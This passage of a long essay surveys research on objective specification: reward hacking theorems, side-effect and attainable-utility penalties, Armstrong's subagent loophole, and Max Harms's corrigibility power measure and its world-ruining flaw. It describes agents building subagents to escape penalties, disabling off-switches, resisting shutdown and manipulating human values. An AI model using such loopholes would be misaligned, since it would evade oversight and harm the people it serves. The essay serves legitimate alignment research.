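The recommender's rise and fall looks like a fairly general pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as optimization for a stand-in objective gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A designer who tests a patched objective with weak optimization may therefore see steady improvement and learn little about what happens past the turning point.

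In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure in bits how much an objective reflects what its designer wants. This measure cannot exceed the length of the message the designer uses to specify the objective. For fixed objectives that score only outcomes, they give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless that message is impractically long. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold no higher than what a system acting without any information would achieve. A list of penalties is one such message, and a short list contains few bits. But their result does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as a ban on running a particular command. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also yields good outcomes.

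*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) examines growth in the option space. Its agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, but its designers evaluate only some of them, and the agent puts too little effort into the rest. Each tool the agent gains adds an aspect to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A designer who writes five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the aspects with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage falls toward zero unless the resources for evaluation also grow with the square of the number of tools.

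That result has the same weakness as the coverage calculation, since Wang and Huang assume that each aspect needs its own share of resources, and one broad check might cover many interactions. They also conclude that the agent's behaviour gets worse as coverage falls. This is less well supported, because they showed earlier that neglect occurs, but not that it grows with the share of aspects left out. Their agent also partly shares the designers' goals, so it can still put some effort into what nobody checks, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which drives unmentioned attributes to the minimum.

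A theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is relevant to empowerment because people mostly value empowerment as a means to other things. In its example, an agent can reach a very valuable final goal by way of an intermediate one, but reaching the final goal commits it to a long period without reward. If the objective gives even a small fraction of the final reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent's best policy is to stay there forever. Similarly, the copilot that Du and colleagues trained with too large an empowerment bonus hovered instead of letting the pilot land.

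*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two 2022 theorems by Skalse and colleagues about when a stand-in reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. When the set of possible policies is continuous in a certain sense, the only unhackable stand-ins either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. The result for finite sets is more encouraging, because a useful unhackable stand-in exists under mild conditions. The five-option example is a finite case, and four penalties fix it. For larger finite sets, the theorem guarantees that a suitable objective exists, but a designer still has to find it.

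*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker standard: a stand-in reward is hackable only if optimizing it does worse than some reference policy. It proves that optimizing a reward repaired by a particular feedback method cannot do worse than that policy. This guarantee would be useful if the reference policy were a cautious human assistant, though the repaired objective could still fall well short of the best one.

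### Penalizing impact instead of particular harms

Researchers had already published work on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, which is to leave alone everything the objective omits. They wanted a single penalty for disturbing the world that would cover broken vases and injured workers without anyone listing them. The many attempts to write one are the best-documented case of researchers repairing a penalty, finding a new fault and repairing it again.

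Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as:

score = task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The penalty weight β should be large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, but small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs. The designer also has to choose the baseline and a way to measure deviation from it, and either choice can be wrong even if the other is right.

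The obvious baseline for a penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the penalty itself causes harm by giving the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this interference. On a scale where 1 is the best score, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with two of the three kinds of penalty tested scored 0.

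The penalty can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this inaction baseline failed in another test, where the belt carries a vase toward its end and the agent earns a reward for taking it off before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

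Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares the world with what it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But the baseline misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has not broken anything yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. Both teams therefore simulate two futures, one with the latest action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing afterward. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment.

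Even that has a flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty, relative to that baseline, for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest using "follow the road" as the default instead, but say such a default is hard to define for every task.

Measuring deviation caused similar trouble. One early measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Breaking a single vase makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred brought the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach. In their test with a box, the agent using relative reachability pushed the box to a place where the agent could still move it, while agents using the older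 measure pushed it into a corner.

They also considered penalizing a drop in empowerment, but found that empowerment stays the same if one reachable state replaces another, so an agent could swap the sushi for a vase without penalty. A penalty on the bystander's loss of empowerment would have the same flaw. An assistant could lock the bystander out of their own office and open a storage cupboard for them instead, leaving their total empowerment in bits unchanged.

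### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the agent could achieve. They give it a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize it for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

Attainable utility preservation divides its penalty by a scaling term and multiplies it by a weight, λ, before subtracting it from the task reward. The method relies on the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including whichever one the designers should have specified.

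The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses because an agent can gain ability by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In five small gridworlds, the full method avoided every fault the researchers tested for, while an ordinary learning agent failed three of the five tests. A version that penalized only losses disabled its off-switch, and a version with the inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, which suggests that one penalty can cover many kinds of harm.

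In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and they counted damage to fragile green patterns, which the reward ignores. This time they used a single auxiliary goal, derived from images that the agent collected while moving at random. They compared the agent with one trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

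| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, with more green patterns around | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

The reductions are impressive because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but they are far from complete. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state protected green cells as well or better in some of the static tasks, but earned less reward. In the task where cells appear at random, it usually earned no reward.

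These agents had nothing to gain from damaging the green cells, which were just in the way. Human empowerment poses a harder case when the harm itself produces the score, as it does when the assistant freezes the bystander. SafeLife shows that a broad penalty can reduce incidental damage by a weak optimizer, but it is much weaker evidence about a strong optimizer that gains from the damage.

Raising the penalty's weight helps only up to a point. In SafeLife, raising λ made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. The five-option example shows how this could happen without the assistant ever choosing the harmless option, unlocking doors. Suppose an impact penalty subtracts 4 bits for freezing, 3.5 for boxes, 3 for reserving routes, and 0.5 each for talking and unlocking doors, since both cause only small changes. Talking then scores 5.0 and unlocking doors scores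 2.5. Multiplying every penalty by the same factor lowers both scores equally, so talking stays 2.5 bits ahead. If doing nothing scores 1 bit, it overtakes unlocking doors at four times the original weight but overtakes talking only at nine times, so the assistant keeps lying until it switches to doing nothing.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the system is in use, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But calibration can't find a good weight when none exists, as in the example above, and a limit on the rate is less reassuring if a single bad outcome could be irreversible.

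### The subagent objection

Stuart Armstrong found a more general way around attainable utility preservation. The penalty measures what the agent itself could do, so the agent can avoid it by having something else act for it. In *Appendix*, he imagines a robot in a long corridor that earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Teleporters line the corridor, and any robot that reaches one can then go anywhere, which stands for becoming very powerful. The penalty tracks how quickly the robot could reach a red button accessible only by teleporter. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so under a heavy penalty it zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one, and so far the penalty has kept it from gaining power.

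Then Armstrong lets the robot build a second robot from parts lying nearby. The builder stays the same distance from a teleporter while it works, so it incurs no penalty. When the second robot is ready, the builder stops acting for good, and under stepwise inaction an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty. The second robot walks to a teleporter and then to the blue button, and the builder gets the reward. This plan beats walking if the walk would take three turns longer than building the robot.

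In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong considers other versions of the penalty. The inaction baseline places some limits on what the second robot can do. A penalty for losing abilities still works, because the builder has to keep those abilities or control a robot that has them. A penalty for gaining power mostly fails, because the builder can give the second robot power that the builder does not control. He concludes that this weakens attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit power, more than it weakens relative reachability. The builder also doesn't need to escape the penalty entirely. Almost anything useful will incur some penalty, so a second robot is worth building if it reduces the total.

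An agent can also lower the penalty without a second robot by restricting its own future actions, since the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. Armstrong's example is a robot that disables its own ability to turn while walking. The robot can then take a short route past the red button because it can no longer turn aside and press it.

Alex Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation, replied to *Appendix* that the main open problem in impact measurement was stopping an agent from separating its measured power from its actual power. A commenter on the longer post traced the loophole to the comparison with doing nothing. The commenter thought simply deleting that comparison would be worse, because the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. In the commenter's view, the penalty fails because it treats humans and subagents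 alike, and a reliable measure would need to include details of the particular environment. Turner disagreed, pointing out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

Turner then proposed using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to pursue its own goal, so it could hardly gain power that mattered without raising the measure. Armstrong answered with a case in which the agent times its construction of a subagent so that, at each step, continuing and pausing would leave the agent equally able to achieve its goal. Turner accepted that his other repairs had not solved the problem, but said that critics had declared the approach doomed before over faults that turned out to be fixable.

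That record supports some optimism about the next repair, especially since the earlier repairs removed real faults and the resulting methods worked in tests. It is weaker evidence that repairs will eventually stop being needed. People found most of these loopholes by thinking about toy worlds, and a capable agent could look for loopholes in a far larger world.

A human-empowerment objective makes this loophole harder to close. A designer could extend the penalty to any increase in power that the assistant causes, for itself or others, but that would penalize it for empowering the user, which is its purpose. If the penalty exempts the user, the assistant can build a security system that obeys only the user and keeps everyone else out of the corridor. This raises the user's empowerment and could leave the assistant's own power largely unchanged.

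## How one formal measure of human power was repaired and then withdrawn

Researchers kept repairing impact penalties, which were meant to limit what an AI does to the world. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on the other half of a human-empowerment objective, the measure of the person's power. He published his measure in 2024 in a series of essays on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep its principal able to understand, correct and shut down the AI. He had already removed several faults by then, and he warned that the final formula was certainly still wrong. The next year he announced a far worse fault and discarded the measure.

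### Comparing what a person does with what they might have done

Harms counts someone as powerful if the world turns out as they want because of what they do. Unlike a measure in bits, his measure includes what people want. The AI doesn't need to know the person's actual values, because the measure averages over many values the person might have had.

The measure has four ingredients:

- x is the environment, including the AI's behaviour.
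- v is a set of values, which rates every outcome.
- a is the person's action.
- d is the outcome in some part of the world, such as what the person eats.

Values affect the outcome through the action, but they can also affect it directly, for instance if someone reads the person's face. At first Harms compared acting with doing nothing:

power = expected rating if the person acts − expected rating if the person does nothing

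An example he uses later, about Queen Alice and her servants, shows why he gave this up. On a scale from −100 to 100, Alice rates pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Suppose the servants always bring what she orders, and bring a random dish if she orders nothing. Her meals then average 70 when she orders and 13.3 when she doesn't, so her power is 56.7. Now suppose the servants can tell what she likes from her body language and bring it as soon as she does anything. She then always gets pizza, so her power is 80 − 13.3 = 66.7, which is higher than when the servants obeyed her, even though they now ignore her orders.

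Harms wanted the score to depend on her actions, so he changed the comparison:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

E stands for an average, and v′ is a second set of values drawn at random from a distribution Q. In the first term the person acts as someone with values v would, and in the second as someone with values v′ would. In both terms everything else responds as if the person's true values were v′, but the outcomes are rated by v. In effect, the formula measures how much Alice would gain, by the standards of v, from ordering as someone with values v would when her real tastes are v′. Servants who read her face would see v′, so any gain has to come from her order.

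Averaging over v gives her power in a given environment:

power(x) = average of localPower(x, v), with v drawn from Q

Harms works out the local power for Alice's own tastes, with Q giving each dish a random rating.

| Servants | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the order 70% of the time and each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring the order | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
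| Read her tastes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

With the unreliable servants, pizza arrives 64.5% of the time and each of the other two dishes 17.75% of the time, which gives the 44.5. The second term is the average of her three ratings, because random tastes make every dish equally likely. With mind-reading servants, the order makes no difference and the two terms cancel. The measure then gives Alice no power even though she gets what she wants, which is the result Harms wanted.

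A reader later asked whether an AI could cheat by pressuring the principal into easy requests, such as always ordering pizza. The formula also handles this case, because if Alice orders pizza whatever her tastes are, both terms involve the same order and her measured power is zero.

### Keeping the AI away from the person's values

The new formula needed a choice of Q. The obvious choice is the actual probability distribution over Alice's tastes, but that gives an AI an incentive to make her tastes less predictable. Suppose she is either a pizza lover, who rates pizza 100 and cake 0, or a cake lover with the opposite ratings, and she always gets the favourite dish she orders. Her power is then 100 times the chance that v and v′ differ. If she is 90% likely to be a pizza lover, that chance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and her power is 18. An AI could raise it to 50 by making her equally likely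 to love either dish.

Harms therefore fixed the distribution Q in advance, giving more weight to simpler sets of values. He calls this preference for simplicity somewhat arbitrary. Any fixed distribution would remove the incentive to randomize, but the weight usually can't be spread evenly because there are infinitely many possible sets of values.

Fixing Q removed one reason to tamper with a person's values without adding any reason to leave them alone. Harms scores an AI's policy π, its complete way of behaving, by how much power it adds compared with π₀, the policy of doing nothing:

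empowerment(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π₀

He calls this empowerment, but its unit is the rating scale and not the bit. An AI that maximized it would reshape a person's values entirely if that raised the score. It might give Alice a drug that stops her ordering mistakes and also changes what she likes. Harms first wrote a measure of manipulation that rises when the AI reduces someone's power or shifts their values:

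manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

P(V | π) is the actual distribution of the person's values under the policy. The similarity term, sim, is 1 if that distribution matches the one under inaction, and falls toward 0 as the two stop overlapping. He then built the similarity term straight into the objective:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

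He multiplied the terms because he couldn't say how many units of power a given change in values was worth. But multiplication still sets a trade-off between them. A plan that triples the gain in power but lowers similarity from 1 to one third gets the same score, so an AI that found a large enough gain would still make a large change in someone's values to get it. Ratings have a maximum, which somewhat limits such trades.

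The finished formula gave the right answer in a simple version of the shutdown problem, which MIRI researchers had posed in 2015. In this version, the AI acts, the principal may tell it to shut down, and the AI acts again. Harms's AI would not shut itself down at the start, even if it knew the principal wanted this, because it could then no longer respond to any other request. It would protect the principal's ability to give an order, then shut down if ordered to. Over many rounds, however, it might refuse to shut down so that it could respond to later requests. This was one reason Harms suggested having it care mainly about the present.

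### What the similarity term got wrong

Harms knew when he published the formula that the similarity term was too blunt. It penalizes an AI for talking with someone about the history of philosophy if the conversation changes what they care about. It might also lead the AI to brainwash people into unlearning what they learned from the conversation.

A reader pointed out that the term would also stop the AI from defending its principal against manipulation by others. The baseline is the values the principal would have had if the AI had done nothing. If a propagandist would have changed those values, then preventing the change moves the principal away from the baseline. Harms agreed, and thought the AI also couldn't supply general tools that the principal might use for protection. In the extreme case, he thought, the AI might change the principal's values itself, as the propagandist would have.

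The same inaction baseline had caused both problems for Krakovna and colleagues' vase-rescuing agent, and Harms suggested a repair similar to theirs. He imagined an AI that has a one in 10^30 chance of doing nothing in any given minute, and that compares the principal's values with what they would be if it did nothing this minute. The AI could then build the principal a fortress against propagandists, since a one-minute pause would hardly affect anyone's values. But the stepwise baseline for side effects missed delayed harms, and this version would probably miss slow persuasion too, because each minute of a years-long campaign would have almost the same effect as a pause.

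Another reader suggested giving each instruction a budget of influence. An AI asked to teach philosophy could change its principal's mind only about as much as ordinary teaching does. Harms liked the idea but quickly thought of a way around it. If a propagandist gave resources to any AI that brainwashed its principal, the AI might use nearly all of its budget to shift the principal's opinions as the propagandist wanted, leaving very little for philosophy.

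### A reward for ruining the world

On 19 November 2025, in an essay called "Serious Flaws in CAST", Harms reported an unexpected problem with the minus sign in the definition of power. CAST is short for Corrigibility as Singular Target, the proposal that he and Potham also set out in their paper.

To show the problem, he makes two simplifying assumptions. A person's action reveals exactly which values it came from, and the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. The AI's behaviour is then a rule, f, that takes the person's true values and the values their action expresses, in that order, and returns an outcome. The definition of power becomes:

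power(x) = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

In the first term, the person's true values are v′ but they act on v. In the second term, true values and action always match. Harms had assumed that the highest-scoring rule was to do what the action asks for. A different rule scores higher:

1. If the person's action does not match their true values, give them what they ask for.
2. If it does match, make the world as bad as possible by the standards of as many likely values as possible.

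When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruining the world doesn't lower the score. When they differ, the first term contains a granted request and the second contains a ruined world, and subtracting something terrible raises the score. Real people mostly ask for what they want, so an AI following this rule would nearly always be in the second case. Harms expects such an AI to make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it could into garbage.

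The two-taste version of Alice shows how large the incentive is. Suppose Q makes the two tastes equally likely, and the kitchen also serves gruel, which Alice rates −100 whichever taste she has. With obedient servants, the score is 0 when v and v′ match and 100 − 0 = 100 when they differ, for an average of 50. Now suppose the servants bring gruel whenever her order matches her true taste, and otherwise bring what she ordered. The score is still 0 when v and v′ match, but it is 100 − (−100) = 200 when they differ, for an average of 100. By this measure, Alice's power has doubled, even though the real Alice, who orders what she likes, gets gruel at every meal.

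This strategy requires servants who know Alice's tastes independently of her orders. Servants who respond only to orders cannot tell which ones are sincere, but the minus sign still distorts their incentives. For them, the formula scores each dish by the rating of the person ordering, minus the dish's average rating under Q. Suppose the kitchen adds anchovy pizza, which the pizza lover rates 90 and the cake lover rates −100. For a pizza lover's order, plain pizza scores 100 − 50 = 50 and anchovy pizza scores 90 − (−5) = 95. The servants therefore bring a pizza-loving Alice the pizza she likes slightly less, because a cake-loving Alice would have hated it.

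Harms had come close to identifying this problem in 2024, when he noted that an AI could raise the score by making worlds that suit one set of values look bad by the standards of the others. He said he wasn't sure how worried to be. He also advised against putting any such formula at the center of AI training, and thought it safer to train on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. But about five months before he announced the flaw, Potham and Harms listed reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility metric among five training methods to investigate, and cited his earlier work for the metric.

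### Two more repairs, and why he stopped

The simplest repair removes the subtraction:

power′(x) = E[v(d)]

As before, the person acts on v while the world responds as if their true values were v′. The other repair keeps the subtraction but brings in a third random set of values, v*:

power*(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d*)]

Here d* is the outcome when the person acts on v′ and everything else responds as if their true values were v*. In both terms, the person's action now matches their true values only by chance, so the AI gains nothing by treating sincere requests differently. In the kitchen with pizza, cake and gruel, the servants score as follows on the three measures.

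| What the servants do | Original power | power′ | power* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bring the order | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Ignore the order and bring her true favourite | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Bring gruel if the order matches her true taste, otherwise bring the order | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Both repairs make obedience score highest again, but Harms found a problem with power′ when a request is unclear. If Alice mumbles her dinner order, the servants do best by bringing whatever suits the average taste in Q. That is harmless for dinner, but if most sets of values would favour the AI gathering power on their behalf, an AI with ambiguous instructions has a reason to gather power until someone clarifies them.

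He complained that power* adds complexity, keeps the minus sign, and still doesn't seem to capture what power means. The anchovy pizza example supports the second complaint, since anchovy pizza beats plain pizza under power* by the same margin as before, while plain pizza wins under power′.

Each repair removed the flaw Harms had just found but left a smaller one. He could have combined the repairs or added more terms, but he decided that the most important lesson was not to trust his own math, and he kept the formula only as a cautionary tale.

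### Which failures fit the argument

Two of the failures in this history are nearest unblocked strategies. The similarity term penalizes the AI for changing a person's values, but the AI can avoid the penalty by changing them as an outsider would have. An influence budget limits how much the AI may change someone's mind, but the AI sells the influence that the budget allows. In both cases the person still ends up with values that somebody else chose.

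The other failures are specification errors. The mind-reading servants scored well because Harms had picked the wrong comparison, and no penalty was involved. The incentive to randomize people's tastes was a side effect of his repair to that comparison. The measure didn't account for brainwashing, and the problem with teaching philosophy came from an overly broad penalty.

The final flaw is the most dangerous, but it fits the argument least well because nothing in the formula had penalized anything like ruining the world. Someone who applied the argument by watching for old effects produced in new ways would have been looking for subtle brainwashing instead. Yudkowsky's related idea of edge instantiation describes this flaw better.

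Arguably, though, this fault is an earlier one in a new form. The first formula also subtracted a baseline, so servants could have raised Alice's measured power to 80 − (−50) = 130 by bringing broccoli whenever she ordered nothing. When Harms changed the baseline, the reward for punishing silence became a reward for punishing sincerity. That looks like what Yudkowsky calls patch resistance, except that Harms hadn't seen this problem and so wasn't trying to fix it.

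People found every fault in the measure by thinking about it, and nobody ran an optimizer on any version. The case is therefore evidence of how well people can check an objective, but little evidence of how often an AI would exploit the gaps. They found the faults before the measure caused any damage, but Harms found the worst one by accident, while working on a toy problem that a reader had asked about. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at MIRI had examined the formula seriously. A small computer search could have found it sooner. The kitchen example has two tastes, two possible orders and three dishes, so the servants could follow only 81 possible rules, and the one that serves gruel to a sincere Alice has the highest score.

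This weakens the case's support for the nearest unblocked strategy argument. Few people had checked the formula, and more checking might have caught the flaw in an afternoon. The case still shows that a careful author who expected to be wrong could publish an objective whose best-scoring policy was close to the worst possible one. It also shows that repairs can introduce new faults, a risk the argument doesn't cover.

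### Whether an almost corrigible AI would help with its own repair

Harms still thinks that corrigibility is the least bad goal to give a powerful AI, if companies insist on building one. He considers it much simpler than human values, so designers have less to get exactly right. He also thinks it should be the AI's only goal. In an interview recorded in October 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast about AI risk, he said that MIRI had failed to design an AI that accepts shutdown because the AI also had another task, and that without this task it would have no reason to resist.

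His main reason is that a near miss might be recoverable. Christiano had suggested that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that starts out close to corrigible would tend to become more so. An AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants that idea to improve, and would help improve it. This matters for patching because an AI in the basin would be the correctable kind that Yudkowsky conceded might never do serious damage.

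In Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen, Harms contrasts this with an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. A flawed version might just switch off, or it might want never to be switched on again and take over the world to make sure of it. Neither outcome helps the designers find the flaw, whereas an almost corrigible AI might report a flaw to them.

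It is hard to predict how an almost corrigible AI would behave. Harms described to 80,000 Hours an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% interested in paperclips. Sabotaging its own repair would serve its interest in paperclips but go against its corrigibility. When asked which would win, he said nobody could know, and he called the whole project extremely dangerous.

Gillen objects in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the ability to make repairs helps only while the designers can see what needs repairing. He compares them to shipbuilders who may test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix every leak that shows up on the lake, but they must then predict what the ocean will do, and more lake tests don't help with that. For an AI, the ocean is the situation after it has spent a long time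 doing research, improving itself and thinking about its own goals. Designers can train away bad behaviour that they notice, but they may not know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test, which would also remove the evidence of the problem.

Harms now accepts much of this. In "Serious Flaws in CAST" he credits conversations with Gillen and others for two changes of mind.

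The first problem is with the picture of a valley, because two AIs can behave almost equally corrigibly and still be built very differently. Perhaps no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, though some can come close. Designers would then have to move to a completely different kind of system to make the last improvement, and a change that large could easily take them out of the valley. One reader replied that designers could take special care over large changes, or might never need them. Another problem is that training itself may push the AI outward, because flattering answers can earn slightly higher rewards than corrigible ones.

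Harms's second change of mind was about feedback. An engineer who hears an engine grinding can work on it until the noise stops, but the fault may remain. Engineers can check by running the engine, but testing a very powerful AI that way could be fatal, so its designers need a theory that tells them what else to check. Harms thinks they don't have one, and expects the useful warning signs to run out well before anyone has built a robustly corrigible AI.

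Readers of Gillen's essay asked why an AI couldn't report a problem just as it began to develop. Gillen agreed that it could, but expected most such changes to happen too quickly, just as people who notice they don't endorse a habit usually notice it all at once. A reader answered that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with long periods of suspicion, so a pastor has time to step in. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy. He also agrees that catching each fault improves the odds, but disagrees about how soon the improvement levels off. His view that repeated correction is almost sure to fail rests on rough personal estimates of how many hidden faults could pass every test, and he admits that searching for such faults could lead him to overestimate their number.

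The history of the power measure somewhat supports his side. Harms and his readers dealt with the visible faults fairly quickly, but the worst one remained. The measure was a short formula that anyone could analyze on paper, and eventually someone did. A trained neural network's goals are not written down, so its designers would have a harder time finding the equivalent of that minus sign. Estimates of the basin's width still rest mostly on intuition. Harms told 80,000 Hours that there had been basically no experiments on corrigibility, and that a single researcher could build a first benchmark by writing scenarios and scoring how different models respond.

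## Building the measure from stated requirements or ranked goals instead of penalties

Harms arrived at his formula by trying a definition, finding a fault and trying again. A designer could instead state in advance the requirements a good measure of power must meet, then work out which formulas meet them. If this worked well enough, premise 3 of the nearest unblocked strategy argument, that the measure does not separate wanted from unwanted influence, would no longer hold.

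In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of this kind but called one of its main ingredients, a logarithm, somewhat arbitrary. In August 2026, they derived the logarithm and most of the other ingredients from explicit requirements. An assistant using their measure needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have. It doesn't form beliefs about what anyone actually wants.

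### Three formulas and the requirements behind them

A goal here is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about, such as being in the study. The measure starts from the person's chance of getting there:

capability = chance that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay

This chance depends on how the person really behaves, including their mistakes. A person's power then combines their capabilities for all possible goals:

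individual power = log2 (sum over goals of capability^ζ), with ζ above 1

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log2 k bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ makes unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, two goals that can each be attained with certainty give 1 bit, but four goals that each succeed half the time give log2 (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because the scale is then symmetric, from −log2 k when chance alone picks one of k outcomes to log2 k when the person chooses.

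The last of the three formulas combines people:

combined power = −log2 (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)), with ξ above 0

A person with little power adds a lot to the sum, which lowers the total. A person with great power adds almost nothing, so giving them more power hardly helps. The assistant's full objective applies similar formulas across time and uncertain outcomes, so it also favours power that is steady and predictable.

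| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to, and a goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect which one gives more power | A sum with one term per goal |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Terms that grow faster than capability does |
| Delaying every goal equally never changes which situation gives more power | Terms of the form capability^ζ |
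| Power in two unrelated situations adds up | The logarithm |
| Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total | With the same rule about delay, the terms 2^(−ξ × power) |

The requirements leave some choices open. Many formulas for capability satisfy them, and Heitzig and Potham picked the simplest. The requirements on timing also allow a version that prefers power to be uneven over time, but Heitzig and Potham rejected it because of the incentives it would create. Designers still have to set seven parameters, most of which express value judgments.

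The parameter ξ, for example, sets how far the assistant may take power from one person to give it to others. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who already has 1 bit can justify reducing someone from 1 bit to none. With ξ = 3, no gain to seven such people would be enough. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. Smaller losses are easier to offset. They calculated that when people have many options, the assistant can make up for taking one option from someone by giving two to a person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many.

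### The corridor under the new measure

In the corridor example, a colleague blocks the user's way half the time, and an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment removes him. Suppose the new measure counts both people, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. For simplicity, the only goals are rooms, delay doesn't matter, and the colleague has four rooms he can always reach.

| What the assistant does | User's power | Colleague's power | Combined power |
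|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | −0.32 |
| Unlocks four more rooms | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.42 |
| Unlocks them and locks the colleague in a cupboard | 3 bits | 0 bits | −0.17 |
| Unlocks them and confines the colleague to two rooms | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| Unlocks them and asks the colleague to stand elsewhere, which works nine times in ten | 2.7 bits | 2 bits | 1.31 |

The polite request now scores highest, although the formula contains no penalties. This is evidence against premise 3. Counting the colleague lowers the score of every strategy that reduces his power, whereas a penalty for removing people would have covered only one behaviour.

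The protection has limits, though. If the colleague ignored requests, the best option in the table would be to confine him to two rooms, which resembles locking him in a cupboard. This option scores well because it leaves him the one bit that the measure protects most strongly, but most people would still object to it. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution of power between people among the likely effects of their objective, and say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when total power goes up. They also expect difficulties over who counts as human in very large settings, which matters because the measure protects only the people in the assistant's model.

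### Behaviour that follows from the measure

Because the measure accounts for human mistakes, it avoids some faults of empowerment. An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment should offer as many options as it can, since empowerment assumes the person uses them perfectly. Heitzig and Potham instead model a fallible person who picks options in proportion to their weights, which are e^β for the option they want and 1 for every other. With β = 3, the wanted option has a weight of about 20, so the person picks it 83% of the time from a menu of five but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100.

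The person's power, with ζ = 2, is 1.8 bits for five options, 2.4 bits for 19 and 1.5 bits for 100. The best length for the menu is

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

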